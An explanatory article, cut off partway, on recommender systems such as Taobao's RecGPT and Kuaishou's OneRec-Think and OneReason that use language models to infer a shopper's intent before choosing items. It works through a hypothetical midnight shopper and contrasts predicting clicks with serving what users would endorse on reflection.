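# Recommender systems that reason about user intent before recommending

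## What recommenders predict and what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a person from a collection too large to look through. It fills the home page of a shopping app, the feed of a social network and the queue of videos after the one now playing. In *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, Zou and Sun (2025) sort commercial recommenders by purpose. Shops and travel sites use them to get people to buy, while news, music and video services use them to keep people reading, listening or watching.

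Most recommender systems work from records of past behavior. Since 2025, a few large platforms have added a step in which a language model works out what a person is looking for before choosing items. The best-documented cases are RecGPT, on Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, and OneRec-Think and OneReason, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes the older approach as learning "clicks from clicks" and proposes inferring the intent behind the clicks instead. But "intent" has several meanings, which can require quite different recommendations.

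A hypothetical shopper recently bought running shoes. This evening she searched for a baby bath thermometer and left without buying one. She has clicked on snack offers close to midnight on several nights. It is now 11:40 p.m., and she opens the app again.

### From a catalog to a screen

The app has to fill her screen almost at once from a catalog of millions of products. Zou and Sun point out that a method that takes minutes to run is impractical even if it improves recommendations, and that companies therefore split the work into stages. *TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, calls this design the common blueprint of the past decade.

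Retrieval, or candidate generation, comes first. It uses little compute to cut the catalog to a short list, about 500 items on a social media platform according to Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026). One common method represents each user and item as a list of numbers, arranged so that users are close to the items they tend to choose. In the notation of *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), retrieval keeps each item i for which sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ, where f_u and f_i are the numbers for the user and the item, "sim" measures how close they are, and τ is a cut-off. The cut-off is set low because later stages can drop a bad candidate but cannot recover an item that retrieval missed.

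Ranking then applies a larger, slower model to the short list. The model estimates how likely the shopper is to click, buy, or stay and look at each candidate, and the system sorts the candidates by a score built from those estimates. A final re-ranking pass may break up runs of near-identical products or serve other business aims.

The model learns to make these estimates from a log. Each time the app shows the shopper an item, it adds a row recording the data available at the time (her purchases, her latest searches, the hour and the price) and what she did next. During training, the model estimates the probability of a click for each row. The training procedure compares the estimate with what happened and adjusts the model's internal numbers (weights) to make later estimates more accurate. After enough rows, the model gives snack offers a high probability for people with a history like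 hers at that time of day. This is log-fitting, which means training a recommender to reproduce patterns in past interactions without an explicit account of why people acted.

Using a newer model does not by itself change what a recommender predicts. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported in January 2026 that the social network X ranks its feed with a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) ported from xAI's Grok-1. It still predicts the probability of engagement, which means anything people do with an item that a platform can count, such as clicking, buying, watching or coming back.

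The top recommendation depends on the measure used to rank items. Zou and Sun list three that online shops use: the share of displayed items that people click, the share that leads to a purchase, and the total value of goods sold. In an invented example, the shopper has an 8% chance of clicking a $4 snack offer and, if she clicks, a 10% chance of buying it. For a $12 bath thermometer, the chances are 5% and 20%. With the same predictions, ranking by clicks puts the snack first, while ranking by expected sales puts the thermometer first, at 12 cents per display (0.05 × 0.20 × $12) against about 3 cents (0.08 × 0.10 × $4).

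Social feeds combine more signals. Brown reproduces a simplified formula in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, while probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news lower an item's score. So engagement is rarely the only factor in the score, though it supplies most of the positive terms.

Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a new version works better. They randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the two groups over the same days. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change rather than from a holiday or a sale. Zou and Sun use these tests to separate research from practice. They kept only papers whose methods had been A/B tested, which left 228 after they excluded advertising. They also note that at the scale these companies operate, even a 1% improvement can be worth a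 great deal of money. An A/B test can show that more midnight snack offers cause more clicks, but the company would have to measure separately whether the people clicking were glad of the offers.

### Models that write before they choose

A language model predicts the next token in a sequence, usually a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) use the term "language model" for any transformer that predicts token sequences this way, including models that handle images. This broad definition matters here because tokens don't have to be words.

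The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train such models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set chosen for a particular job. For a recommender, that set might pair shopping histories with good written descriptions of what each customer wants, and the model learns to imitate the descriptions.

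Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example to imitate. The model produces an output, a scoring rule turns that output into a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The scoring rule therefore determines which outputs training favors. If the rule only checks whether the predicted item matches what the shopper clicked next, the model gets a reward of 1 for predicting the midnight crisps and 0 for predicting the thermometer, however sensible the thermometer was.

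Some models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted each line to fit. A model with a trace checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. A trace can change the answer because the model predicts the answer from a sequence that includes the trace. For the shopper, a trace might read, "Bought running shoes, searched for a bath thermometer, so perhaps there is a new baby in the house."

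Recommendation mostly has no single right answer. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) notes that several items can be plausible at once and that a user's intent is never directly observable.

A language model also needs a way to name the products it recommends. Recommenders have traditionally given each item an arbitrary number. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of book #892, a label that carries no information about the book, so the system has no basis for recommending a new title when it arrives. A semantic ID replaces the number with a short code of learned tokens, built so that similar items share parts of their code. Software first converts an item's text or pictures into a list of numbers. It then finds the closest entry in a fixed table of patterns, records that entry as the first token, and uses further tokens to encode what the first one left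 out.

*Not All Branches Are Equal* (2026) examined four-token codes by comparing pairs of items that shared tokens in some positions and differed in others. Two running shoes, for example, might share their first two or three tokens and differ only after that. The paper found that later tokens have no stable meaning of their own. Their meaning depends on the tokens before them, much as "number 12" in an address means little without the street.

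With items in this form, recommendation becomes a matter of predicting the next token. *Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives the standard formula. The preference of user u for an item with the code (c₁, …, c_m) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on u's history and on the tokens already produced:

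P(item | u) = P(c₁ | u) × P(c₂ | c₁, u) × … × P(c_m | c₁, …, c_{m−1}, u)

If the four tokens of a thermometer's code have probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the thermometer's score is their product, 0.03. The model can also generate a reasoning trace before the code. In *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation* (2026), a short round of supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reason before recommending, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for accurate recommendations.

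### What "intent" can mean

Jannach and Zanker (2024), in *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems*, collected 85 papers on recommenders that take intent into account and found that few define the term. In some papers, intent is a purpose, such as shopping for someone else. In others, it is an interest in a product category or the last few things a person clicked. At least three meanings need to be separated, and a recommender would show the shopper at 11:40 p.m. a different screen for each.

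In the narrowest sense, her intent is the next item she will interact with. Generative recommenders learn to predict that item. Given her habits at this hour, the best guess is another snack offer, so the recommender shows her crisps and chocolate. This definition makes predictions easy to check, because the log soon records whether she clicks.

Jannach and Zanker would not call a system intent-aware just because it predicts the next item well. Their example is the "customers who bought this also bought" list, which may show alternatives to a product or accessories for it but is not designed to determine which the customer needs.

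**The goal of the visit.** Jannach and Zanker use "intent" only for a person's current motivations, not the tastes they develop over years. The best clue to the shopper's goal is her unfinished search. To help her with it, the screen would show a few bath thermometers to compare, with perhaps a baby bath or a hooded towel below them. The running shoes are irrelevant tonight, and so are the snacks unless she came back for them.

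Even a plain search doesn't reveal the shopper's goal, though. If she has a newborn at home, nappies will be useful for a long time. If the thermometer is a present for a colleague, she may want gift wrap and then nothing more for babies. Jannach and Zanker stress that intent is usually unknown and that systems infer it from the user's actions unless someone asks. Intent can also change while the system is computing. Zou and Sun describe shoppers who switch product categories within seconds.

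A person's **reflective interests** are what they would endorse wanting after thinking about it, as opposed to what draws a click in the moment. Lazar and colleagues make a similar distinction between revealed and considered preferences. Revealed preferences are the choices people make among the options they notice, while considered preferences are the choices they would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Brown arrives at the distinction through the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated the desires we have from the desires we want to have.

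This matters most for the snack clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a formal model of such conflicts and describes a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips without meaning to. A host who takes the empty bowl as proof of enjoyment refills it, even though the guest may not want any more. If the shopper regrets her midnight snacking, a screen that served what she wants on reflection would leave out the snack offers at this hour and might show a training plan or a high-visibility running vest.

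It is reasonable to expect such a gap in late-night eating. Bevet, Niles and Pope (2018), in *You can’t “nudge” nuggets*, surveyed 128 students in a University of Vermont dining hall that served food until half past midnight. How much the students said health mattered to their late-night choices was unrelated to the food they had taken. But the menu at that hour was mostly fried or reheated, so some students may have wanted something healthier and not found it.

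The gap can change recommendations for news as well as food. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read news articles and how much they ideally would want to. The researchers trained a separate model on each set of ratings and tested both on new participants. The models chose different articles for 2,504 people in the main comparison. The model of ideal preferences tended more toward personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences tended more toward a story about a paternity scandal.

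None of this settles what the shopper herself would endorse, because the log would look the same for different motives. She may be feeding a baby at midnight and be content with her crisps, in which case hiding them would be slightly condescending. She may have bought the running shoes to stand in all day at work.

Often the three meanings agree. If she wants a thermometer, would be glad to have one and will click on the first one she sees, a system using any of the three will show her the right product. When they differ and a recommender reasons before recommending, it also matters which of the three it infers and which it optimizes for. A model could correctly write that she hopes to run more and snack less, and the platform could use that statement to find the snack she is least likely to resist, perhaps one with "protein" on the label. Conversely, a ranker that only predicts sales could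 put the thermometer first without representing her goal.

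## How Taobao's RecGPT turns behavior into stated interests

RecGPT uses language models to infer what a shopper is looking for and describe it in text. A separate ranking stage predicts what she will do and orders the items on her screen. The system runs in "Guess What You Like", the feed on Taobao's home page. Alibaba described the first version in July 2025, a second in December 2025 and a third in July 2026. In May 2026 it also described a small model that runs on the shopper's phone.

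All of these systems infer intent from behavior. Inferred intent is a statement or internal code for what a user wants but never stated. The systems derive it in quite different ways, and each gives different weight to the midnight shopper's snack clicks, unfinished search and running shoes.

### From a history to a list of interests

In version 1, a language model reads a shopper's history and lists her interests. Taobao users average more than 37,000 records each, according to *RecGPT Technical Report*, but the model can read at most 128,000 tokens at a time. The history therefore needs filtering and shortening first.

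The filter runs before any model reasons about the shopper. It keeps purchases, searches, favorites, items added to the cart, and clicks that took some deliberation, such as opening a product's detailed view or reading its reviews. It drops ordinary clicks, which the Alibaba team considers too noisy to show a shopper's interests. For the shopper at 11:40 p.m., it keeps the running shoes and the thermometer search and drops most of the snack clicks.

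A language model then shortens each product description to essentials such as name, category and brand. Software groups the records by day for the past month, by month for the rest of the past year and by year for anything older, and merges entries that involve the same items. A resulting line might read "March (search, purchase), May (search) | running shoes, sports socks". This compression raises the share of histories that fit into the model's input from 88% to 98%.

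The prompt gives the model the role of a shopping guide, along with the compressed history, the user's age, gender and location, and a list of preset interests to which the model can add its own. The model must reason step by step before it answers and favor lasting interests over passing needs. It should check that the evidence is spread over time and not rely on a single action or a short burst of purchases. It writes an average of 16.1 interests per user, and Alibaba refreshes them every two weeks.

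These rules make the profile stable but slow to update. The model should ignore a single search, such as one for a bath thermometer, and even a strong signal could take up to two weeks to reach the list. Jannach and Zanker would probably call most of the list long-term preferences rather than intent.

Another rule requires the model to compare purchases with the user's age, gender and other attributes, and leave out apparent gifts that don't fit them. This is sensible when a 25-year-old man buys his mother a jar of anti-wrinkle cream and doesn't want to see more of it for months, but it works badly for a man who buys make-up for himself. The model might take a bath thermometer as evidence of a baby in the house if the buyer is a woman of 30, but as a present if she is 65, even though she may be raising her grandchild. *RecGPT Technical Report* doesn't break down its pass rates for interests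 by age or gender, so it is hard to tell how often the rule goes wrong.

### What counts as an interest

The Alibaba team counts an interest as correct if it meets two criteria, "reasonableness" and "willingness". It uses this definition to select training examples and to grade the results.

An inferred interest is reasonable if the user's history supports it. A tennis racket in the history supports an interest in tennis, but merchandise from the anime series "The Prince of Tennis" is not evidence that the user wants to play. An interest in yoga fails if the model inferred it from yoga pants, because the user may just like the clothes. An interest in smart-home gadgets fails if the model invented the purchases used to support it.

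To meet the willingness criterion, an interest must come from "voluntary affection and personal choice", not outside pressure, survival needs or the demands of a situation. Tennis also passes this test. "Purchasing household necessities" fails, even for someone whose history is mostly cleaning products, because buying them is a daily need, not a hobby. Learning a skill for work also fails. The team kept the examples that passed for training, and the model learned to write lists like them.

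The wording brings willingness close to reflective interests, since an interest has to fit a person's "values, experiences, or aspirations". But willingness only separates what people like from what they have to do, which isn't the same as what they would endorse on reflection. Most people would, on reflection, endorse having detergent in the house or passing an accounting exam, yet the criterion excludes both because it counts them as needs. Crisps eaten at midnight could meet the criterion because the shopper chooses to eat them, even if they later regret it.

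Liking and need are hard to separate in practice. *RecGPT Technical Report* showcases a 30-year-old woman in Hangzhou who had searched for qipao dresses, baby sun hats and an adjustable children's desk. The model gave her two main interests, "Fashion styling" and "Parenting and baby care", but a sun hat for a baby is at least partly a necessity.

Human evaluators applied both tests to the output of four models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that Alibaba used as a teacher, had a pass rate of 70.00%. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B reached 59.74% as released and 77.28% after tuning on the selected examples. The live system uses a tuned version of TBStars, a Taobao model that needs less compute because it activates only 3.5 billion of its 42 billion parameters at a time. Its pass rate was 74.39%. If that rate holds across the user base, about four of a typical user's 16 interests would fail.

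The evaluators applied written criteria to a record of behavior. An interest that passes is plausible to an informed stranger, but the shopper might still disagree with it.

Checking by hand is slow, so the team also tuned a language model to do the grading. It agreed with human experts on 76.89% of interests. That is only about 12 percentage points better than a judge that approved everything, since the published precision and recall imply that the experts had passed about 65% of the interests in this test. The experts rejected one in five of the interests the tuned judge approved. Agreement on products was much higher, at 93.08%, probably because it is easier to determine whether a product exists than why somebody wants it.

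### From interests to products

"Parenting and baby care" covers thousands of products, so version 1 then turns interests into item tags, which are short product descriptions such as "waterproof non-slip hiking boots". The model that writes the tags receives the user's interests, attributes, purchases, searches and clicks. The snack clicks that the filter kept out of the shopper's interest list can therefore still influence her tags.

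The model must write at least 50 tags per user and attach an interest and a rationale to each. For the tag "foldable pet case", for example, the interest is cat ownership and the rationale is that the user has a cat and cares about portable storage. A good tag fits its interest, draws on the user's record, is specific enough to search with, and names a product that exists. "Mountaineering outdoor sports equipment" is too broad, and calcium powder for the elderly is a bad tag for a 20-year-old with no relevant history. The deployed model's tags passed all four tests 88.80% of the time, compared with 80.00% for DeepSeek-R1.

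For the woman in Hangzhou, the tags included "Linen-blend Wide-leg Coordinates" and "Baby Bath Temperature Sensor". The midnight shopper might not get the sensor, even though she is looking for one, because the prompt forbids tags for anything the user has clicked on, bought or searched for in the past month. The rule is meant to keep recommendations fresh, but it blocks the thermometer along with the snacks and the running shoes. The tags are better suited to suggesting what she might want next, such as a hooded towel, than to helping her finish tonight's search.

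Retrieval then has to find real items for the tags. Version 1 adds a list of numbers for the tag to the ones for the user and the item. If h_u, h_v and h_t stand for the lists of the user, the item and the tag, the system computes:

behavior score = h_u · h_v

tag score = h_t · h_v

final score = β × behavior score + (1 − β) × tag score

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a high score when the lists point the same way. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much past behavior counts relative to the tag.

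Suppose the tag is "Baby Bath Temperature Sensor". A snack offer has a behavior score of 0.9 and a tag score of 0.05, while a thermometer has 0.3 and 0.95. With β at 0.5, the thermometer ranks higher, at 0.625 to 0.475. With β at 0.8, the snack ranks higher, at 0.73 to 0.43. For the same inferred intent, β determines which item ranks first.

The selected items then go through ranking and re-ranking, which version 1 leaves unchanged. So the language models can put a thermometer on the short list, but the user may not see it if the ranker predicts more clicks on other items.

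### Splitting a shopper into personas

After the launch, Alibaba extended version 1 with several parallel language-model routes, each given different extra information, such as the weather or trending events. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (Yi, Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as wasteful because every route processed the same history, about 32,000 tokens on average, and 13.46% of their output was duplication.

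In version 2, a language model called the planner reads the user's history, attributes and interests, along with current information about weather, season and events. It divides the user's needs into personas, each covering one side of the user's life. For each persona, a separate "expert" model writes tags. An arbiter then evaluates all the tags together and selects the ones that best fit the user without repeating each other.

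*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* illustrates this with a 35-year-old woman in Tianjin in autumn, when the weather was cooling and the Mid-Autumn Festival and Halloween were coming up. The planner produced a ladies' fashion expert, a children's products expert and a health expert. The fashion expert proposed a wool-blend cardigan. The children's expert proposed a hydrating lotion for the dry season and a Halloween costume. The health expert proposed adjustable dumbbells, citing her past interest in fitness. The arbiter kept everything except the costume.

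Here the inferred intent depends on the day as well as the person, so it comes closer to the goal of a visit than version 1's fortnightly list does. But everyone in Tianjin has the same weather, so a cardigan on a cold day is a reasonable guess for almost any customer and can look more personal than it is.

The planner also works from a shorter history. An embedding model converts each product title or search query into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into a single unit that the language model can process like a word. For example, a 12-token title for plush cotton slippers becomes one unit. To preserve product details in the unit, the team trained the network on questions about the product, such as what the slippers are made of and which season they suit. One user's history shrank from 21,349 tokens to 5,158, and the average history fell from 32,000 to 11,000. The experts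 process even fewer tokens because they work from the persona instead of the whole history, but they can't recover a need the planner has missed.

Version 2 also changes how the results reach the screen. The items from this process compete for space with items from Taobao's existing recommender, and a formula determines which of them get extra exposure. Each item i receives the score

h_i = s_i + α(o_i − ō) + r

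where s_i is the revenue the platform expects from clicks on the item, o_i is the revenue it expects from purchases, and ō is the average of o over all the candidates. The weight α sets how much purchases count. The term r goes up when too few of these items are getting through and down when there are too many. An item gets exposure if h_i is above a threshold λ.

As an invented example, suppose λ is 1, α is 0.5 and r is 0.1. The dumbbells have an s of 0.6 and bring in 1.0 more than average from purchases, so they score 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2 and appear. The lotion has a higher s, 0.8, but brings in 0.2 less than average, so it scores 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 and doesn't appear. The exact solution would show the lotion 80% of the time, but Taobao treats intermediate scores like this one as zero because the live system has to respond quickly.

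This formula doesn't measure how well an item fits the persona. The fit affects which items become candidates, and the system then chooses among them by expected revenue. The r term protects exploration to some extent, since the platform sets a minimum number of items that must get through.

### A memory of each user

Both earlier versions infer who the user is from scratch each time, which takes a lot of computation. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (Zheng, Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the input for a very active user at about 55,000 tokens per pass and attributes about 95% of the computation for intent analysis to the planner.

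Version 3 reads the full history once and condenses it into memory units, each describing one pattern in the user's behavior. A unit has a label, usually from a prepared list of several hundred, and a summary in plain language. It also records preferred brands and when the pattern was active, and identifies the supporting records by number. The summary of one published unit, labeled "K-pop Fandom", describes a devoted fan of a girl group who pre-orders albums, collects merchandise and goes to concerts. The activity starts in March 2023 and peaks that June and from August to October.

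Every two months, a model updates the memory using the existing units and the behavior since the last update, but not the original history. It rewrites units for which there is new evidence, leaves the others unchanged, and creates new units for behavior that doesn't fit any existing one. In the team's example, the model rewrites an "Infant Care" unit about formula and nappies for a baby of up to six months to cover toddler toys and walkers. It leaves a unit about running unchanged and adds one for a first-time pet owner. Between updates, the planner works from the memory plus recent behavior, so it can use the shopper's thermometer search immediately. The change reduces the computation needed to model users by 55.8%.

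The memory in version 3 records behavior patterns, and *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* lists repurchase cycles and brand loyalty among the things worth remembering. This makes version 3 better at anticipating what people need, such as formula and nappies, which would have been hard to justify under the willingness criterion. It also makes the stored profile less like a list of what people love.

Human annotators judged 82.89% of 2,514 pattern labels in the memory to be correct, so about one in six was wrong. They also found that 95.27% of 21,268 pointers led to records that belonged to the pattern. That rate is reassuring because someone who sees "badminton" in a unit can look up the purchases behind it. Neither check covered the written summary, where claims like "devoted fan" appear. The annotators also examined only the initial memory, not one that had been updated several times. Updates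 don't revisit the original history, so a mistake in the first reading could last a long time unless new behavior contradicts it.

### Adding product codes to the tags

Tags lose information when the system matches them to products. Even a tag as specific as "rotating adjustable badminton racket stand" matches a broad mix of products and doesn't identify which of them the user would choose. Version 3 therefore has the model produce semantic IDs alongside tags.

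Each semantic ID in version 3 consists of two tokens with 32,768 possible values each, which allows about 1.07 billion IDs. The team built the IDs from each item's text, pictures and attributes, and used pairs of items that often occur together in behavior logs as examples of similarity. It discarded pairs whose text and pictures had little in common. The IDs therefore reintroduce the co-occurrence patterns that the RecGPT reports criticize older systems for relying on. The team did this deliberately, because these patterns carry knowledge about shoppers that language lacks.

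The model, built on Qwen3-14B, learns the codes by translating in both directions between codes and product titles or tags, and by predicting the codes of the products a user clicks next. Learning the codes can make the model lose abilities it already had. When the team trained it without general text, its accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell to 4.70%, from 94.31% for the original model. With general text included, accuracy was 92.65%.

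Codes are more personal than tags. Two randomly chosen users shared 11.36% of the product categories their tags covered, but only 4.61% of those their codes covered. Codes improved retrieval modestly. The top 500 results included the item the user later chose 15.03% of the time when the search used tags alone, 15.39% with codes alone, and 15.71% with both.

### Ten tokens in place of a trace

An expert can reason about the user in a written trace before it writes its tags. The traces version 3 learned from average about 2,300 tokens, far more than the tags themselves. Generating them one token at a time for hundreds of millions of users would be too slow and expensive, so the team replaced them with latent reasoning, in which a few internal tokens, rather than readable text, hold the intermediate computation.

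The process starts with ordinary text. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes traces, and the RecGPT model learns to imitate them. Software then cuts each trace into consecutive segments of up to 20 lines and assigns one latent token to each segment. For a trace of N lines, the number of latent tokens is

K = min(⌈N/20⌉, 10)

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A trace of 130 lines gets seven tokens. A trace of 260 lines would need 13, but the limit is ten, so its last 60 lines have no token.

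At this point the tokens are blanks with random numbers behind them. To give them some content, the team replaces random stretches of the traces with latent tokens and trains the model to predict the text around the gaps. After that comes reconstruction. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* illustrates it with a short trace by a badminton-equipment expert, which runs roughly like this:

1. This is a serious player who prefers full-carbon rackets and premium grips.
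2. The recent clicks suggest rackets, strings, grips and court shoes.
3. Keep the ten most specific tags and drop broad categories.

In the easiest exercise, a latent token replaces the second step, and the model has to reconstruct that step from the rest. In a harder one, tokens replace the first and third steps. In the hardest, latent tokens replace the whole trace, and the model has to reconstruct it from the user's information, the tokens and the final tags. This training pushes each token to encode the content of the segment it replaces.

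In live use, the model produces up to ten of these tokens, then generates the tags directly. This cuts average output from 2,840 tokens to 122, and the time for a batch of 1,000 requests from 1,020 seconds to 295.

People can't read the tokens, but the model can turn them back into text on request. Alibaba calls this text a faithful rationale, but "faithful" is a strong word because the model is also given the user's information and the finished tags when it writes the text. In one published case, a car owner's profile already states that she likes cute cartoon-style decorations. The decoded text repeats this, mentions a Miffy phone case and a cartoon sunshade from her clicks, and ends with the ornament and sunshade the system had already chosen. A capable model could write much of that without the latent tokens. A better test would be to swap in another user's tokens and check whether the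 text changes. Version 3 also goes through reinforcement learning after this stage, which might move the tokens away from the text they were first trained to encode.

### The badminton player from start to finish

*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* gives the example of an anonymized Taobao user. From the user's history, the system first produced memory units for technology, badminton, baby care and home improvement, among others. The user then looked at customized keyboards and searched for and clicked on products from Astrox, a line of Yonex rackets marketed for attacking play. The system added the keyboards to the technology unit and the Astrox products to the badminton unit. The baby-care unit shifted to solid food and early education, home improvement stayed the same, and running became a new unit.

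The planner uses this memory and the recent behavior to set up personas, including an expert in badminton equipment. The expert receives its persona and the user's recent clicks, with each item represented by a short title and a semantic ID. It produces ten latent tokens, which decode to a description of a serious player with an offensive style who needs full-carbon rackets, strings and maintenance tools. The expert then writes tags for such products and adds semantic IDs to each tag. The retrieval model combines the tags and IDs to find actual items.

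Much of this is well founded. Someone who keeps searching for a particular line of rackets is probably interested in badminton, and strings are a sensible thing to show them. The "offensive style" is less certain. It may come only from the kind of racket the user looked at, and beginners also buy the rackets that professionals use. A mistake here would hardly matter for choosing products, since the user would see the same rackets either way, but it would matter more if someone took the sentence as a description of the person.

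This is also an easy case, because the three meanings of intent probably agree. Unlike in the midnight snacks example, the memory doesn't have to record whether the shopper wants to keep a repeated habit.

### Inferring intent on the phone

Even when the memory includes recent behavior, a server needs time to collect that behavior and respond. *RecGPT-Mobile* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model on the phone, a compressed version of the roughly 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B. The model uses the user's latest actions to write the search query she is most likely to type next, and a retrieval module runs that query and returns items.

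Intent here means the goal of a visit, expressed as a predicted query such as "baby bath thermometer" that can later be checked against the log. Most of the training examples come from purchase and search records, including what people searched for after buying something. The model runs on four Taobao pages: payment confirmation, shipment tracking, the shopping cart and the order list. On most of these pages the user has just bought something, so the best guess is often an accessory, such as socks after running shoes.

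Running a language model constantly would drain the battery, so the phone first checks whether the user's interests have shifted. Software assigns each recent action a label, such as a product category, and compares the current mix of labels with the mix when the model last ran. The comparison produces a drift score:

drift = 0.4 × ΔH + 0.3 × (1 − J) + 0.3 × JS

ΔH is the change in entropy, which measures how widely the actions are spread over categories. J is the share of categories that appear in both periods. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two periods' category mixes are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) with base-2 logarithms. The model runs only if the score is above 0.8.

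Suppose the shopper had been looking only at running shoes and now splits her attention equally among four kinds of baby products. The entropy of her browsing rises from 0 to 2, and the two periods share no categories. The score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.4, and the model runs.

If she switches from looking only at running shoes to looking only at bath thermometers, her intent changes completely, but her attention is just as concentrated as before, so ΔH is 0. The score is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the model stays off. With the published settings, a change of subject can never trigger the model unless the spread of interests changes too. The live app may have other triggers, since Zhang and colleagues also mention "specific high-intent actions" as a cue for building the prompt. The published formula detects a shift to wide browsing better than a switch from one clear goal to another.

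The small model's queries are decent for its size. A larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters graded them for relevance, logic and style. Tuning raised the average score from 0.677 to 0.829, and compressing the small model for the phone lowered it to 0.794. These grades measure whether a query looks like a reasonable next step, which may not be what the shopper had in mind.

Taobao is also trying to follow changing intent from the server side. 凤凰网科技's *阿里硬核少年技术节5.0开幕，发布AIGX技术体系四项成果* (2026), a news report on an Alibaba technology festival, describes a system called DREAM that runs in the same home-page feed as RecGPT. DREAM adds a control layer above the existing recommender, in which several expert agents infer the user's state in real time. The stated aim is to move from tailoring the feed to each person to tailoring it to each person at each moment.

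## How generative recommenders reason before choosing an item

RecGPT writes a description of what a shopper wants and leaves other models to choose the products. In Kuaishou's OneRec series, a single model reads the codes of items in a user's history and outputs the code of the next item. The original OneRec does this directly, but OneRec-Think (October 2025) and OneReason (June 2026) first reason about the user.

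### Why item codes alone leave nothing to reason in

OneRec represents the videos a user watches on Kuaishou as a sequence of codes and learns what kinds of video tend to follow others. *OneReason Technical Report* calls these regularities "flat transition patterns".

Reasoning needs steps between the evidence and the conclusion. For example, the inference "she may have a new baby" would explain the midnight shopper's search for a bath thermometer and suggest recommending a hooded towel. A model that has only item codes can't express that inference. It could generate extra codes before its answer, but they would only name more products.

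The codes that generative recommenders use to identify items are new to a language model. Adding them to its vocabulary isn't enough, because each new token's embedding starts as random numbers, with no connection to words like "baby" or "bath". The model has to learn that connection before it can reason about a user's history written in codes.

### How OneRec-Think connects codes to words

*OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from a Qwen language model with 8 billion parameters. It added 24,576 tokens, 8,192 for each of the three positions in a video's code, which allows about 550 billion codes. The first stage of training froze the language model and adjusted only the vectors that represent the new tokens, using profiles that mix codes with ordinary text. One sample profile describes a man in Beijing who searched for space-opera novels and liked a video about the Andromeda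 galaxy. The video appears in the profile as a code followed by its caption. To predict the words around that code, the model has to associate it with astronomy.

The model was then trained on four tasks together. About 66% of the data was for predicting the next item in a history, 24% consisted of the mixed profiles, and the rest was split between describing an item from its code and predicting ordinary text. The mixture was meant to stop the model from going back to treating codes as arbitrary labels, which could happen if it only predicted the next item.

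The model connects codes to products only approximately. In a test on Amazon beauty products, it correctly identified one code as a manuka honey skin cream but categorized it as a cleanser instead of a lotion. It also described a 15-color concealer palette as having 25 colors.

The model also needed examples of reasoning, but nobody had recorded why users watched each video. Liu and colleagues therefore took a video a user had watched, selected the ten earlier videos in the user's history most similar to it, and had the model generate an explanation of why someone with that history would watch it. In a shortened example, the selected videos cover sourdough, knife skills, Italian pasta, kitchen organization and stand mixers, and the next video is about French pastry. The explanation is that the user has progressed from basic skills to more demanding projects, so pastry is a natural next step.

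The model then learned to produce the same explanation and the same video from the complete history, which in this example contains 13 videos. Training minimized

loss = −[Σ log P(explanation tokens) + Σ log P(item-code tokens)]

Every token carries the same weight in the training loss. If the explanation has 100 tokens and the item's code has three, about 97% of the loss terms concern the wording of the explanation. A later round of reinforcement learning emphasizes predicting the right item.

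Selecting evidence by its similarity to the answer can make almost any next video seem to follow naturally from a user's history. If the same user had watched a football match next, the procedure would have gathered the football clips and explained those instead. In the pastry example, the explanation even contains the pastry video's code before the model recommends anything.

*Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation* (2026) includes a case study in which OneRec-Think's reasoning traces contained vague statements, misidentified items in the user's history, and treated the item to be predicted as one the user had already seen. Training on explanations written with knowledge of the answer could cause that last error, though one case can't establish that it did.

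On Kuaishou, the model sometimes inferred much more than a user's tastes. In one trace, it inferred from a user's gaming videos and hardware comparisons that they wanted better performance, which led to videos about monitors. In another, it concluded from sports and military videos and searches about teenage rebellion that the user was having trouble as a parent.

### Reasoning backwards from behavior

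OneRec-Think did not clearly perform better when it wrote a reasoning trace than when it answered directly. The Kuaishou team suspected that the model had not learned the item codes well enough and that its traces were poorly structured. OneReason, built on Qwen3-8B, is meant to fix both problems.

The design is based on the idea that recommendation reasoning is abductive. Abduction starts from observations and looks for a hypothesis that would explain them, as a doctor does when inferring flu from a fever and aching muscles. More evidence can overturn the hypothesis, whereas in deduction the premises guarantee the conclusion. When someone searches for a thermometer, the hypotheses include a new baby and a present for a colleague. A recommender has to pick one or more of these and predict what the person will want next.

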